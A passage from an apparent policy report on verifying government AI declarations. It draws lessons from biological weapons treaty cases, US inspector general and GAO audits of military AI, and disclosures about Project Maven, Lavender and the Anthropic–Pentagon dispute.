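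The legal argument was over the wording of the treaty's first article, which has two parts. One part bans germs and toxins unless the type and quantity have a "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful" justification, so a state may keep anthrax to test a vaccine. The other part bans weapons and delivery equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" and contains no exception for defence. CIA lawyers concluded that the replica was lawful because the agency had built it for a defensive purpose. A State Department official replied that building even a partial model of a germ bomb was forbidden, whatever the reason.

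Outside experts also disagreed about whether the research was legal. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, thought it "foolish, but not illegal". Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation". Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, a biologist at the Federation of American Scientists, told The American Prospect that the treaty allowed both Pentagon projects but not the CIA's bomb. Even if the harshest critics were right, the United States had a bomb with no fuse and a factory that made harmless material, while the Soviet Union had been preparing to produce germ weapons by the ton.

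The omission from the annual returns is less open to dispute. *Defending Against Biodefence* (Rosenberg, 2003) reports that the United States had declared none of these activities. Rosenberg suspects that officials found it convenient to assume that only the Pentagon's official biodefence programme counted, even though the CIA, the Energy Department and other parts of the Pentagon were taking on similar work. Raymond Zilinskas told The American Prospect that such research was permissible if a government did it openly and reported it, and that the United States had done neither.

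The public learned of the projects because officials talked to reporters, about four years after Clear Vision started, and not through domestic oversight. The CIA said it had briefed the appropriate congressional committees on all its work. If so, the cleared overseers knew, but no foreign government learned anything from them. Oversight inside the executive branch was patchy. The White House found out about Clear Vision only after it had begun, the Pentagon never reported the Nevada factory to the White House, and nobody briefed President Clinton on any of the projects. His administration could hardly have filed a complete return.

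### The rejected protocol

Negotiators had spent most of the previous decade on a protocol that would have given the treaty an inspection system. The final draft would have required states to disclose the sites of any defensive research involving gene-splicing or the germs most likely to be used as weapons, and to admit international inspectors to those sites. In July 2001, weeks before the Times article appeared, the United States became the only country to reject the draft, and the negotiations stopped.

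Administration officials told Miller and colleagues that keeping projects like these secret was a significant reason for the rejection. The Ohio laboratory the Pentagon had chosen to make the anthrax would probably have been open to inspection. Many national security officials also feared that the disclosures would show adversaries where the United States was most vulnerable. Two weeks before the rejection, the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, had conceded to a House subcommittee that several agencies did biological work whose purpose could look ambiguous, and that they had refused many of the proposed monitoring measures in order to protect that work.

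Pentagon spokesperson Victoria Clarke denied any connection between the secret projects and the decision. She said the protocol had many problems and would make biodefence very hard. The administration also argued that surprise inspections could reveal drug companies' commercial secrets.

On the officials' account, this is a clear example of an open society refusing a declaration because of what it would have to disclose. But it does not fit the usual argument very well, because the officials were worried about foreign inspectors and adversaries, not their own country's auditors, courts or newspapers. They were making a version of the transparency–security trade-off argument, which a closed state could also have made. Closed states never had to show whether they would have accepted the protocol, because the United States refused it first.

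The roles have since changed. Governments began discussing verification again in 2023, in a working group on strengthening the treaty. After Russia raised procedural objections, the annual meeting of the parties in December 2025 dealt only with procedure. CBW Events (2025), which reports on the treaty's meetings, noted that about a dozen delegations spoke and none explicitly supported the Russian position.

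### What exposure cost each state

The American disclosures drew little public criticism abroad. Brugger found that European governments, which had strongly supported the protocol, stayed silent. One European official said privately that many were concerned because the revelations would make it "much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate biodefence. The same official thought the United States would have been the first to accuse another country doing this research.

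It is unclear how much of the silence reflected a mild view of the offence. The attacks of 11 September came a week after the article, and Rosenberg reports that American allies said privately that sympathy had overshadowed their anger. Leonard argued instead that governments seldom make much of an arguable violation unless they have an unrelated motive for raising it. An equally minor omission in an AI declaration could still cause a crisis if the rival wanted a way out of the agreement.

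The disclosures do not seem to have damaged American security, since the Pentagon said afterwards that no critical information had been lost. The damage to the treaty is harder to measure. Rosenberg argues that conducting secret threat research while refusing inspections encourages other countries to do the same and call it defence. That is plausible, but she does not name a government that started a programme because of the American example.

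Moscow faced worse consequences. It came under two years of private pressure, made a humiliating public admission and promised in writing to admit foreigners to military sites. In 2024 Washington was still imposing sanctions over Russia's chemical and biological programmes. But Moscow also limited the damage. It did not keep the promise of access, and the officials who had run the programme kept their jobs.

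The open state faced lighter consequences than the closed one, which is nearly the reverse of what critics of verification would expect. But the Soviet offence was far more serious, which could explain the whole difference. A fair test would need two omissions of about the same size, and there is no such pair in the treaty's history.

### Who files returns, and who reads them

Participation in the annual returns has risen steadily. Fewer than half of the parties filed in any year before 2021. A record 113 filed in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). By 12 September 2025, 108 of the treaty's 189 parties had filed for that year, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

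Whether a country files is a poor guide to how open it is. According to the support unit's table, Russia, China, Belarus, Cuba and Saudi Arabia filed every year from 2017 to 2021, while Iceland, Costa Rica, Jamaica and Botswana did not file at all. This difference probably has more to do with staff and expertise than with secrecy. Shearer, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *BWC confidence-building measures*, interviewed 53 diplomats and independent experts, who described the first return in particular as a lot of work for a small government. North Korea is an exception. The State Department says it has filed once, in 1990, to report that it had nothing relevant to declare.

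A state can also file every year and still leave out something large. China has filed every year since 1989, but the State Department believes that it had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and says that no Chinese return has ever mentioned it. The department's own claims also need some care. It states that Iran filed only two returns between 2011 and 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the support unit's list of countries that filed in at least three of the five years to 2025, which includes Iran.

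Governments can publish their returns or restrict them to the other parties, and most restrict them. Shearer and colleagues counted 31 public returns out of 104 in 2023, and in August 2025 the public share was 35%. The support unit's totals do not separate democracies from other states, so they cannot show whether democracies publish more often. Several interviewees suspected that some governments had chosen the restricted setting years ago and never reconsidered it.

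A rival government can read a restricted return, but the journalists, scientists and local critics who might notice that something is missing cannot. If an open state filed a restricted list of its AI models, it would therefore have less to fear from its own press, and the rival could no longer rely on that press to check the list.

The rival may not read the list closely in any case. At a workshop in 2024, the support unit asked national officials responsible for the treaty whether they read other states' returns. Of the roughly 60 who answered, 29% said never, 30% said hardly ever, and only 7% said regularly. The treaty has no budget for translating returns and no procedure for following up on a suspicious one. But two rivals with a bilateral AI agreement would presumably read each other's lists far more carefully than a small country reads 112 foreign laboratory reports.

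Shearer and colleagues' interviewees also thought states were unlikely to report anything incriminating or anything others could not already find out. If they are right, an unverified list from a closed state would contain roughly what foreign intelligence agencies already knew. An open state's list would be longer, mostly because more of its programmes were already public.

### Open Skies in 1955

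The Soviet rejection of Eisenhower's plan for mutual aerial photography shows the same inequality from the closed state's side. The terms were identical for both countries. According to *Eisenhower presents his "Open Skies" plan*, each would declare every military installation on its territory by handing over maps, then let the other's aircraft verify the maps.

The proposal would have affected the two countries very differently, because Washington knew much less about Soviet bases than Moscow knew about American ones. According to the Stimson Center, Eisenhower judged that the United States had more to gain than to lose from mutual transparency because the Soviet Union was a closed society. Nikita Khrushchev called the proposal an "espionage plot".

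The Soviets had a military reason to object. Maps and photographs of every base would have given the Americans targeting data that, as Krass noted, they lacked, and secrecy helped protect the weaker side's forces. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, had proposed inspectors on the ground, so Moscow did not oppose all inspection. When Washington offered in October to include American bases overseas, the Soviets still refused.

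The episode shows that equal terms can favour the open state, and that its leaders may propose them for that reason, though it doesn't prove that Eisenhower was acting in bad faith or that fear of a first strike was the only Soviet motive. A Chinese official could similarly argue that equal terms for declaring AI programs would favour the United States. If each side had to declare the location of every military data centre, Washington would learn much more than Beijing, and the declaration would also serve as a list of targets for sabotage or missiles.

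### How far the cases carry over to AI

These cases show that a closed state can hide an enormous programme for more than a decade while belonging to a treaty that bans it, and that an open state can leave secret work out of its declarations for years, even when some of its legislators know about it. They can't establish how often either happens.

Two cases reveal little about the odds of exposure, as a rough calculation shows. Pasechnik defected about 14.5 years after the treaty entered into force, and the Times article appeared about four years after Clear Vision began. If each programme's chance of exposure was the same every year, the best estimates are roughly 7% a year for the Soviet programme and 22% for the American one. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 22% for the Soviet programme and from about 0.6% to 60% for the American one. These ranges overlap so much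 that the dates alone do not prove that the open state was easier to catch.

The relative sizes of the programmes make the asymmetry more believable. The Soviet effort employed tens of thousands of people, according to Miller and colleagues, so it should have leaked sooner than a few small projects did. But nobody can count the programmes that never came to light. Rosenberg cites a source who told her the US Army had made hundreds of bomblets at its Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland in the late 1990s. If other American projects stayed hidden for longer, the 22% is too high.

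Even a 22% annual chance of exposure would be of little use for AI, because a hidden program would have a better-than-even chance of lasting two years, by which time the government will probably have replaced the model. A secret AI model may also need far fewer people than a network of germ factories, and so have fewer potential defectors. The Soviet case depended on a senior scientist who was allowed to travel to a conference, and a government that has studied it could keep such people at home.

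The American omission may better show how a democracy's AI declaration would go wrong. According to Rosenberg, the gap came from a narrow idea of which programme counted, so no one had to lie. A list of military AI models could fail in the same way if the Defense Department compiled it and left out an intelligence agency's model, or if an office left out a hacking model it had built to test its own defences because it did not consider it a weapon. Only someone with access to all of those agencies could find the gap before a reporter did.

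## What auditors and legislatures have made public about government AI

On paper, US inspectors general can demand documents and interviews inside their own agencies, and one has a legal right to information from all 18 parts of the US intelligence community. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works across the whole government. These offices have been examining military and intelligence AI for at least six years and have published a fair amount, nearly all of it about management problems such as late policies, vague contracts and unclear responsibilities. A rival could learn the names of some AI programs and a few prices from these reports, but could not use them to check a list of models.

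### The scale of what they oversee

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, opened in December 2025 with 80,000 users and had 1.5 million by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). It started with Google's Gemini. At the end of August, the department added a version of ChatGPT for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*). ChatGPT and Grok are now open to about 3 million military and civilian staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

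The published user numbers are hard to compare. Constantin counts 1.5 million daily users, but *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) gives the same figure simply as the number of workers who use the platform. In September, more than 2 million people used it in one week, and *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) puts the number of heavy users at roughly a quarter of that.

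DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that defence officials had recently built 100,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, on GenAI.mil. All of them presumably ran on a handful of commercial models. A declaration that listed models could cover them in a few lines, but one that listed systems might need 100,000 entries, most of which would be out of date before a rival had read them.

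The classified side is much harder to measure. The companies that signed the May 2026 agreements were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia and Reflection, according to *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, an article from SOAA, an advocacy group for special operations forces. The department described the purpose as "lawful operational use", which rules out very little.

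### Four systems out of more than 200

A House report accompanying the defence authorisation act for 2021 asked GAO to assess the Pentagon's AI resources and plans. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that the Pentagon had started an inventory of its AI but had left out classified activities, and that it had no overall plan for completing the inventory. The document is the public version of a report from the previous month and omits information that the Pentagon considered sensitive.

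The department agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations, and GAO has since closed six. It closed the inventory recommendation because the department had given the White House budget office a roadmap for cataloguing its AI investments, which shows that a plan existed but not that the inventory is complete. The remaining recommendation was to define which parts of the department are responsible for what. In August 2026 officials were still working on it and expected to finish by April 2027, five years after GAO asked.

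Two later reviews found similar gaps. In June 2023 GAO reported that many parts of the department were buying AI without department-wide purchasing guidance, according to the trade publication Inside Defense. GAO then found that the department could not say exactly who belonged to its AI workforce, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO urges Pentagon to better define and identify its AI workforce*. Congress had asked for that review too. The department only partly agreed with GAO's recommendations and complained that GAO had confused two ways of classifying jobs, which GAO rejected.

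The fullest public account of particular military systems is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which two senators, Gary Peters and Thom Tillis, had requested. GAO studied 13 purchases at four agencies. For the civilian agencies it picked most of them from the inventories of AI uses that those agencies publish. The Defense Department is exempt from publishing one, so GAO chose from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities. It selected four:

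- **NIPRGPT** is an Air Force chatbot for staff across the department.
- **Cyclops** uses computer vision to improve targeting for the XM-30, a planned Army combat vehicle.
- **Project Linchpin** is the Army's effort to build shared infrastructure for AI and to test it.
- **Maven** analyses imagery to pick out potential targets, which people then assess. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency runs it.

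The auditors therefore saw the whole list, while the public saw about 2% of it. Even the whole list might not correspond well to a declaration of models, since one activity can use several models and several activities can share a model.

Some of what GAO published would interest a foreign analyst. Army officials told the auditors they had rejected a proposal to license AI for the XM-30 at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. That implies a fleet of at least 1,600 or 1,700 vehicles. Officials also admitted that the department had first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, and so could not hold suppliers to their weekly deadlines.

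But the report doesn't include information about how well Maven or Cyclops works, though it does include that kind of information about civilian systems. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, for example, told GAO that a model for assessing storm damage struggled to tell different types of dwelling apart, and that they expected it to make mistakes in regions that looked unlike its training images. Comparable information about Maven would help an adversary work out where to hide a tank, and the report contains none.

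The report was also old by AI standards when it appeared. GAO spent 18 months on the work and analysed contracts only up to February 2025. GenAI.mil opened ten months later and was approaching 1.5 million users within weeks of the report's publication. GAO instead examined NIPRGPT, a much earlier Pentagon chatbot.

Outsiders also cannot track how quickly the military's total is growing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that reported uses of AI at 11 other agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. GAO left the Pentagon out of that count because of its exemption.

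### One law, three audits

The intelligence authorisation act for 2023, which Congress passed as part of that year's defence authorisation act, gave the intelligence agencies deadlines for adopting AI. Each agency had to report to Congress on its efforts by June 2023, and its inspector general had to audit its progress by the end of 2024. Because the inspectors general answered the same questions at about the same time, their public reports are good for comparing how much different agencies reveal.

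The Energy Department has a small intelligence office that draws on the expertise of its national laboratories. *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy’s Integration* (2024), a full public report by the department's Office of Inspector General, found that the intelligence office had met one of 13 requirements, mostly because it was waiting for the Director of National Intelligence to issue guidance. The auditors described the office's AI in general terms, saying that it used tools from other agencies and planned to introduce several of its own.

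The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the Drug Enforcement Administration's intelligence office had a single AI tool, which sorted and summarised foreign news reports about drugs. The office's staff reviewed thousands of investigative reports a month by hand to produce about 800 intelligence products. The FBI had started an inventory of all its AI uses, including those on national security systems, but the auditors did not publish it.

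The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, probably has much more AI than either of those offices. Its inspector general completed the same audit, but the public finding is a single sentence in the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), which states that the agency's AI governance was still evolving and that there were "opportunities" to strengthen it.

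The same legal duty produced a detailed report on an office with one AI tool but only one sentence on the NSA. Of the three agencies, a rival would care most about the one that disclosed the least, though three cases are too few to establish a general pattern.

The two longer audits also show how a government could file a false list without intending to. The Energy auditors excluded AI that the department's laboratories developed with money from other intelligence agencies. That boundary is sensible for an audit of one department, but a declaration that used it would miss those systems unless the paying agency reported them. The DEA's single tool came from another intelligence agency, so it could appear on two lists or on neither. FBI officials told auditors that suppliers sometimes build AI into their products without saying so. Suppliers still rarely provide a full list of their software's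 components, and without one the FBI may be running AI it does not know about.

Agencies need time to list their AI systems even when they aren't hiding any. The FBI sent out three rounds of questions between March and November 2024, starting with systems that analyse images, and expected to finish in December. The Justice Department's public inventory for 2025 has 315 entries, but the department acknowledges withholding some information, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*.

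Congress had asked these auditors how far the agencies had got in adopting AI and what was slowing them down, and the auditors criticised the DEA for not exploring more uses of it. An auditor with those instructions looks for missing policies and missed opportunities, and none of these auditors was looking for hidden models. To check a declaration, a legislature would have to ask its auditors to search for AI that the agencies had not reported, which is a more hostile exercise.

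### What the Pentagon's inspector general keeps classified

The Defense Department's inspector general has examined AI repeatedly since 2020. Whether the public can read the result depends heavily on the subject.

| Date | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Oversight of Project Maven's contracts | Public |
| October 2022 | The NSA's integration of AI | Classified |
| August 2023 | Defence intelligence agencies' use of language technology | Classified |
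| November 2024 | Strategy and policy at the department's AI office | Public |
| February 2026 | The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's integration of Maven | Classified |

The public reports are about contracts and policy, and the classified ones are about intelligence agencies using AI. Project Maven has been the subject of both kinds. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) examined whether officials had followed purchasing rules. The officials had not documented how they were supervising the contracts, and the inspector general warned that supervision could lapse as staff changed. According to Defense One (2022), the agreements in the report were three contracts with ECS Federal and one cooperative agreement with Carnegie Mellon University. Four years later, the evaluators examined how an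 intelligence agency had integrated Maven, and they classified the whole report.

A report marked as classified may still be publicly available. The Department of Defense inspector general's web page for *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) marks the report as classified but links to a copy in the office's freedom of information reading room. Inside Defense reported in 2021 that the inspector general had announced the evaluation in August 2020, dropped it the following July and revived it a month later as a joint project with the NSA's inspector general. The evaluation was meant to cover AI in signals intelligence, the interception of communications.

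The public could have learned more about actual systems from the 2024 evaluation. The inspector general's office had chosen the subject itself and planned to cover the AI products that the department's central AI office was buying and building, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon IG office shares new details about its unfolding evaluation* (2024). After finding that basic policies were missing, the evaluators dropped the products and concentrated on the policies. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) reported that a directive setting out the AI office's responsibilities, due in June 2022, was still a draft two years later. The office has since finished it, according to Federal News Network.

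Public documents can reveal details about classified reports. In June 2026 the Department of War Office of Inspector General published a memo, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), announcing a check on earlier recommendations. (The Defense Department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) The memo gives the title and date of the classified Maven report and indicates that some of its recommendations are still open. A foreign intelligence officer could infer that the agency's use of Maven has problems, and would know which document to try to steal.

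Some announcements reveal even less. The same month, the Department of War Office of Inspector General (2026) announced an "Evaluation of a Classified Program" whose objective is also classified. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the program involves AI, but an announcement about a classified AI program would look the same. The AI projects that the office describes clearly in public tend to be less sensitive. In September 2025, for example, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2025) announced a review of AI in the medical screening of recruits.

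### What a rival could do with the reports

A rival that read all of this would know that Maven, Cyclops, Linchpin and NIPRGPT existed, roughly what each was for, and who had supplied some of them. It would also have scattered prices and a long record of missed deadlines. It would not know the names and versions of the models on any classified network, their test results, the data behind them or the operations they support.

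Much of what auditors do publish is about weaknesses. MeriTalk describes an audit of Advana, the Pentagon's main data platform, which draws on 437 other systems. The inspector general found that the AI office had not put in place several required controls on the connections between them. This finding helps a hacker, who learns that the connections are worth probing, but it doesn't help somebody trying to verify a declaration, because a platform can run the same models whether its controls are good or poor. American auditors publish such weaknesses every year, and the Pentagon seems to tolerate it, unlike the British admirals who opposed inspections between the wars.

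An open state can therefore be heavily exposed without being easy to verify. When Coe and Vaynman's model is applied to domestic oversight, its chance of detection is the chance that an auditor finds the undeclared AI model multiplied by the chance that the finding gets out.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, a deal needed a detection chance of about 10.5% per round. Suppose American auditors have a 60% chance of finding an undeclared model, but only 10% of such findings become public. A rival relying on published audits then has a 6% chance of learning about the model, which is too low for a deal and only slightly above the 5% assumed for the closed state. To reach 10.5%, about 17.5% of the findings would have to become public. The rival's total chance would be higher than 6%, because journalists, courts and spies would also add to it.

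The 60% may also be too high. None of the public audits reports that an agency hid an AI system from its overseers. That could be because no agency has hidden one, because auditors were not looking, or because the finding is in a classified report. The closest case is an innocent omission. While GAO was choosing purchases to study for its 2026 report, the leaders of one civilian agency told it about a recent use of AI that was not in the public inventories.

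### Deadlines, access and dismissals

The claim that domestic oversight exposes democracies holds only if the overseers can get the facts. In the 2023 act, Congress ordered audits and also required each agency to report on its own AI work by 21 June 2023. By September 2024 neither the FBI nor the DEA had sent a report, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. The Energy Department's intelligence office had not sent one either, and hoped to finish that October. The public knows that these three agencies missed the deadline by more than a year only because of the audits.

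Inspectors general also have uneven access to information. The NSA's inspector general reported full cooperation and no interference in the six months to March 2025. A year later, the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026) describes "substantive delays" in getting information. That office is supposed to see across all the agencies, and the law gives it direct access to everything it needs, but it has no technical means of reaching most records held outside the Director of National Intelligence's own organisation. It often has to request them through officials who are under investigation themselves or close to those who are, which creates "opportunities for concealment or obstruction".

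The two accounts are compatible. An inspector general inside one agency can see that agency's systems fairly well, but the official responsible for the gaps between agencies cannot readily see into any of the agencies. The borrowed DEA tool and the Energy laboratories suggest that declarations are most likely to go wrong in those gaps. Michael Atkinson, who previously held that official's post, told Congress in 2019 that he was worried about how little was going into oversight of intelligence agencies' AI (C4ISRNET, 2019).

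Tracing spending could also reveal an undeclared model, but this is difficult. Independent accountants could not give an opinion on the NSA's financial statements for 2024 because the agency did not have enough evidence for some large balances. Auditors also could not give an opinion on the Director of National Intelligence's statements for 2025. An auditor could not rule out hidden AI spending from either organisation's accounts, though the audit results do not mean that either is hiding any.

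Part of the law is also secret, because Congress attaches classified annexes to some of its spending and intelligence acts that cleared members can read but the public cannot. The intelligence community's inspector general mentions that the classified annex to the 2026 defence spending act contains a new rule on which committees must receive the office's reports. The office keeps the details of its delays in a classified version of its own report. Some results of its work on AI are still public, since its discussions with Congress led to several AI provisions in the intelligence authorisation act for 2026.

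The political independence of these offices has weakened since January 2025, when President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. He did not give Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. In September 2025, federal judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate those who had sued, partly because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

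It is hard to tell how the dismissals have affected oversight of AI. The Pentagon inspector general's office has continued to work on the subject and finished its Maven evaluation a year after the dismissals. But that report is classified, so outsiders can't judge whether it is as critical as it would have been under the previous inspector general. An inspector general who fears dismissal might also avoid certain subjects, and outsiders would have no record of the evaluations that were never started.

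The executive branch can also refuse to disclose what it is doing. In November 2026 The Information reported that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the framework the government uses to test companies' AI models. The framework covers commercial models before their release, not the government's own systems, although companies such as OpenAI and Google supply both commercial customers and the government.

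Weaker oversight would make the United States less exposed, but it would also give Beijing less reason to believe an American declaration. The net effect on a negotiation could be small if, as the audits suggest, Beijing was already learning little about American models from inspectors general.

### Britain, Russia and China

The British government has more formal control over what its overseers publish. The Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of nine members from both houses of Parliament, oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It must send each report to the prime minister before Parliament sees it, and must remove anything the prime minister considers damaging to the agencies' work. The committee must then state in the report whether it has removed anything. A rival would learn that material was withheld, much as it does from the title of a classified American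 audit.

The National Audit Office, Britain's counterpart to GAO, reports to Parliament and publishes most of its work. In its 2024 survey of AI in government, 37% of the 87 public bodies that replied had already deployed AI. Like GAO's totals, that figure shows how common AI is without identifying the models. American auditors therefore do not seem unusually discreet. Democracies with quite different institutions publish counts and criticism while protecting the systems themselves.

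Closed states also have audit offices, which sometimes publish their findings. Russia's Accounts Chamber formally answers to parliament and publishes reports on public spending, but much of the defence budget is secret. China's National Audit Office presents a yearly report to the national legislature, and the published version names ministries that have misused money. But the office works under the premier, and a separate office under the Central Military Commission audits the armed forces.

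Those arrangements indicate who would receive a finding and could use it, but not how good the auditing is. China's military auditors might be very good at finding undeclared models, in which case Beijing could file a more accurate declaration than Washington if it chose to. An American inspector general who found an eleventh model would normally have to tell congressional committees run partly by the president's opponents, even if the public never found out. A Chinese military auditor would report to a commission whose chairman, Xi Jinping, also leads the party and the state.

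## What leaks, reporting and court cases have revealed

Leaks, reporting and court cases have revealed the kind of information about government AI that American auditors keep classified, including one targeting system's error rate. Such disclosures have also come from closed states more often than critics of verification tend to assume. But most of them concern programs that somebody found objectionable, and a declaration would also have to cover uncontroversial ones.

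### Google's part in Project Maven

The Pentagon never hid the existence of Maven, its project for analysing drone footage. A foreign analyst could have read on an official website that the deputy defense secretary set it up in April 2017 and that it would field software by the end of the year to pick out 38 classes of object. Its chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, described that plan at a technology conference that summer, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*.

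The Pentagon did not disclose who was building its AI for drones. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had won a contract in September 2017 and tried to conceal it by working through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia. Someone described the work on an internal Google mailing list, and employees who had no permission to speak publicly talked to reporters. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron) broke the story in March 2018. A Pentagon spokesperson still declined to confirm who the contractors were.

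Several thousand Google employees signed a letter of protest and nearly a dozen resigned. In June the company told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019. The Intercept found that Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, though executives had played it down as a $9 million contract.

Maven continued without Google. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. The leak therefore lost the program a supplier but did little lasting damage to the capability. A rival checking a declaration would have learned one company's name from the leak, for a system it already knew about.

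### Lavender

The disclosure about Israel's Lavender system revealed much more, because it came from people who had used the system. In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers described it to the journalist Yuval Abraham for *‘Lavender’*, an investigation that +972 Magazine published with the Hebrew outlet Local Call and shared with The Guardian. They said the army used Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants, as many as 37,000 at one point. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that officers often spent around 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. American auditors have published no such error rate for Maven.

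The Israeli military denied parts of the story and confirmed others. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, it rejected "outright" the idea that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. A spokesman defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged targets (UPI, 2024). The military also maintained that Lavender was "simply a database", a description that Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares with the officers' account. Under a declaration of AI systems, whether Lavender belonged on the list would depend on how that dispute was settled.

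The articles appeared almost six months after the war began, and the army has not said when it built the system. Outsiders already had hints. According to The Conversation, an Israeli official had talked about a first "AI war" in 2021, and in November 2023 the military acknowledged using automatic tools to produce targets quickly. The leak revealed the system's name, scale and error rate. It started a long argument about the laws of war, but the military did not announce that it would stop using Lavender.

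### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Court proceedings revealed much of the information that came out of the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that covered "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to give up the two exclusions and said in a public statement on 26 February 2026 that its contracts had never included either use. A week later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of national security systems.

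Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In such cases, the government normally has to hand over the administrative record, the file behind its decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) draws on three months of emails between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael, exchanging draft contract language. Anthropic had not seen some of the documents behind the designation before it sued.

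According to Anthropic's own evidence, Claude Gov, its version for national security users, records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and it cannot alter a model or switch it off after installation. To update Claude Gov, the company has to train a replacement, which the department and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

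The case also touched on a military operation abroad. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in it. Press reports in the court file linked the complaint to the contractor Palantir and the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals ruling. Even with the government's file, the district court could not tell whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the task.

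The lawsuits exposed the relationship between buyer and seller in unusual detail. A foreign analyst could learn from them which uses the contract allowed and that a copy of Claude on a classified network stays the same until somebody replaces it. But the court's account of the facts does not include how many models the military ran or which version was on which network, and a declaration of models would mostly cover information of that kind.

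In August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September, however, a divided appeals court upheld a separate designation under another law, finding that the department had excluded the company because of the contract term, not its advocacy. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

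Meanwhile the department kept its demand and changed suppliers, which other companies will have noticed. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for treating it as a risk, so a supplier that disagrees with the Pentagon in future may prefer to do so quietly.

### Why suppliers make secrets harder to keep

The sources on Lavender were soldiers, but both American disclosures came through companies. A military laboratory can restrict knowledge of a model to cleared staff who know they could go to prison for talking. A government that buys its models also has to deal with the seller's engineers, lawyers and salespeople, and often with subcontractors and cloud providers. Many of these people never expected to do defence work, and some can find another job fairly easily if they fall out with their employer. The company itself can also sue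 the government.

Even a small risk of disclosure per person could add up quickly as more people know about a model. If each of them independently had a 0.1% chance of disclosing it in a given year, the chance of at least one disclosure that year would be about 5% with 50 people and about 63% with 1,000. The 0.1% is invented, and real people do not act independently, since anger spreading on one mailing list can prompt hundreds of them to act at once.

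Companies can lower that risk, and Google seems to have done so. In 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. News of the deal leaked before Google had told its staff. Around 1,000 people eventually signed a letter of protest, fewer than in 2018, and this time Google kept the contract. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, as saying that Google responded to that episode by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

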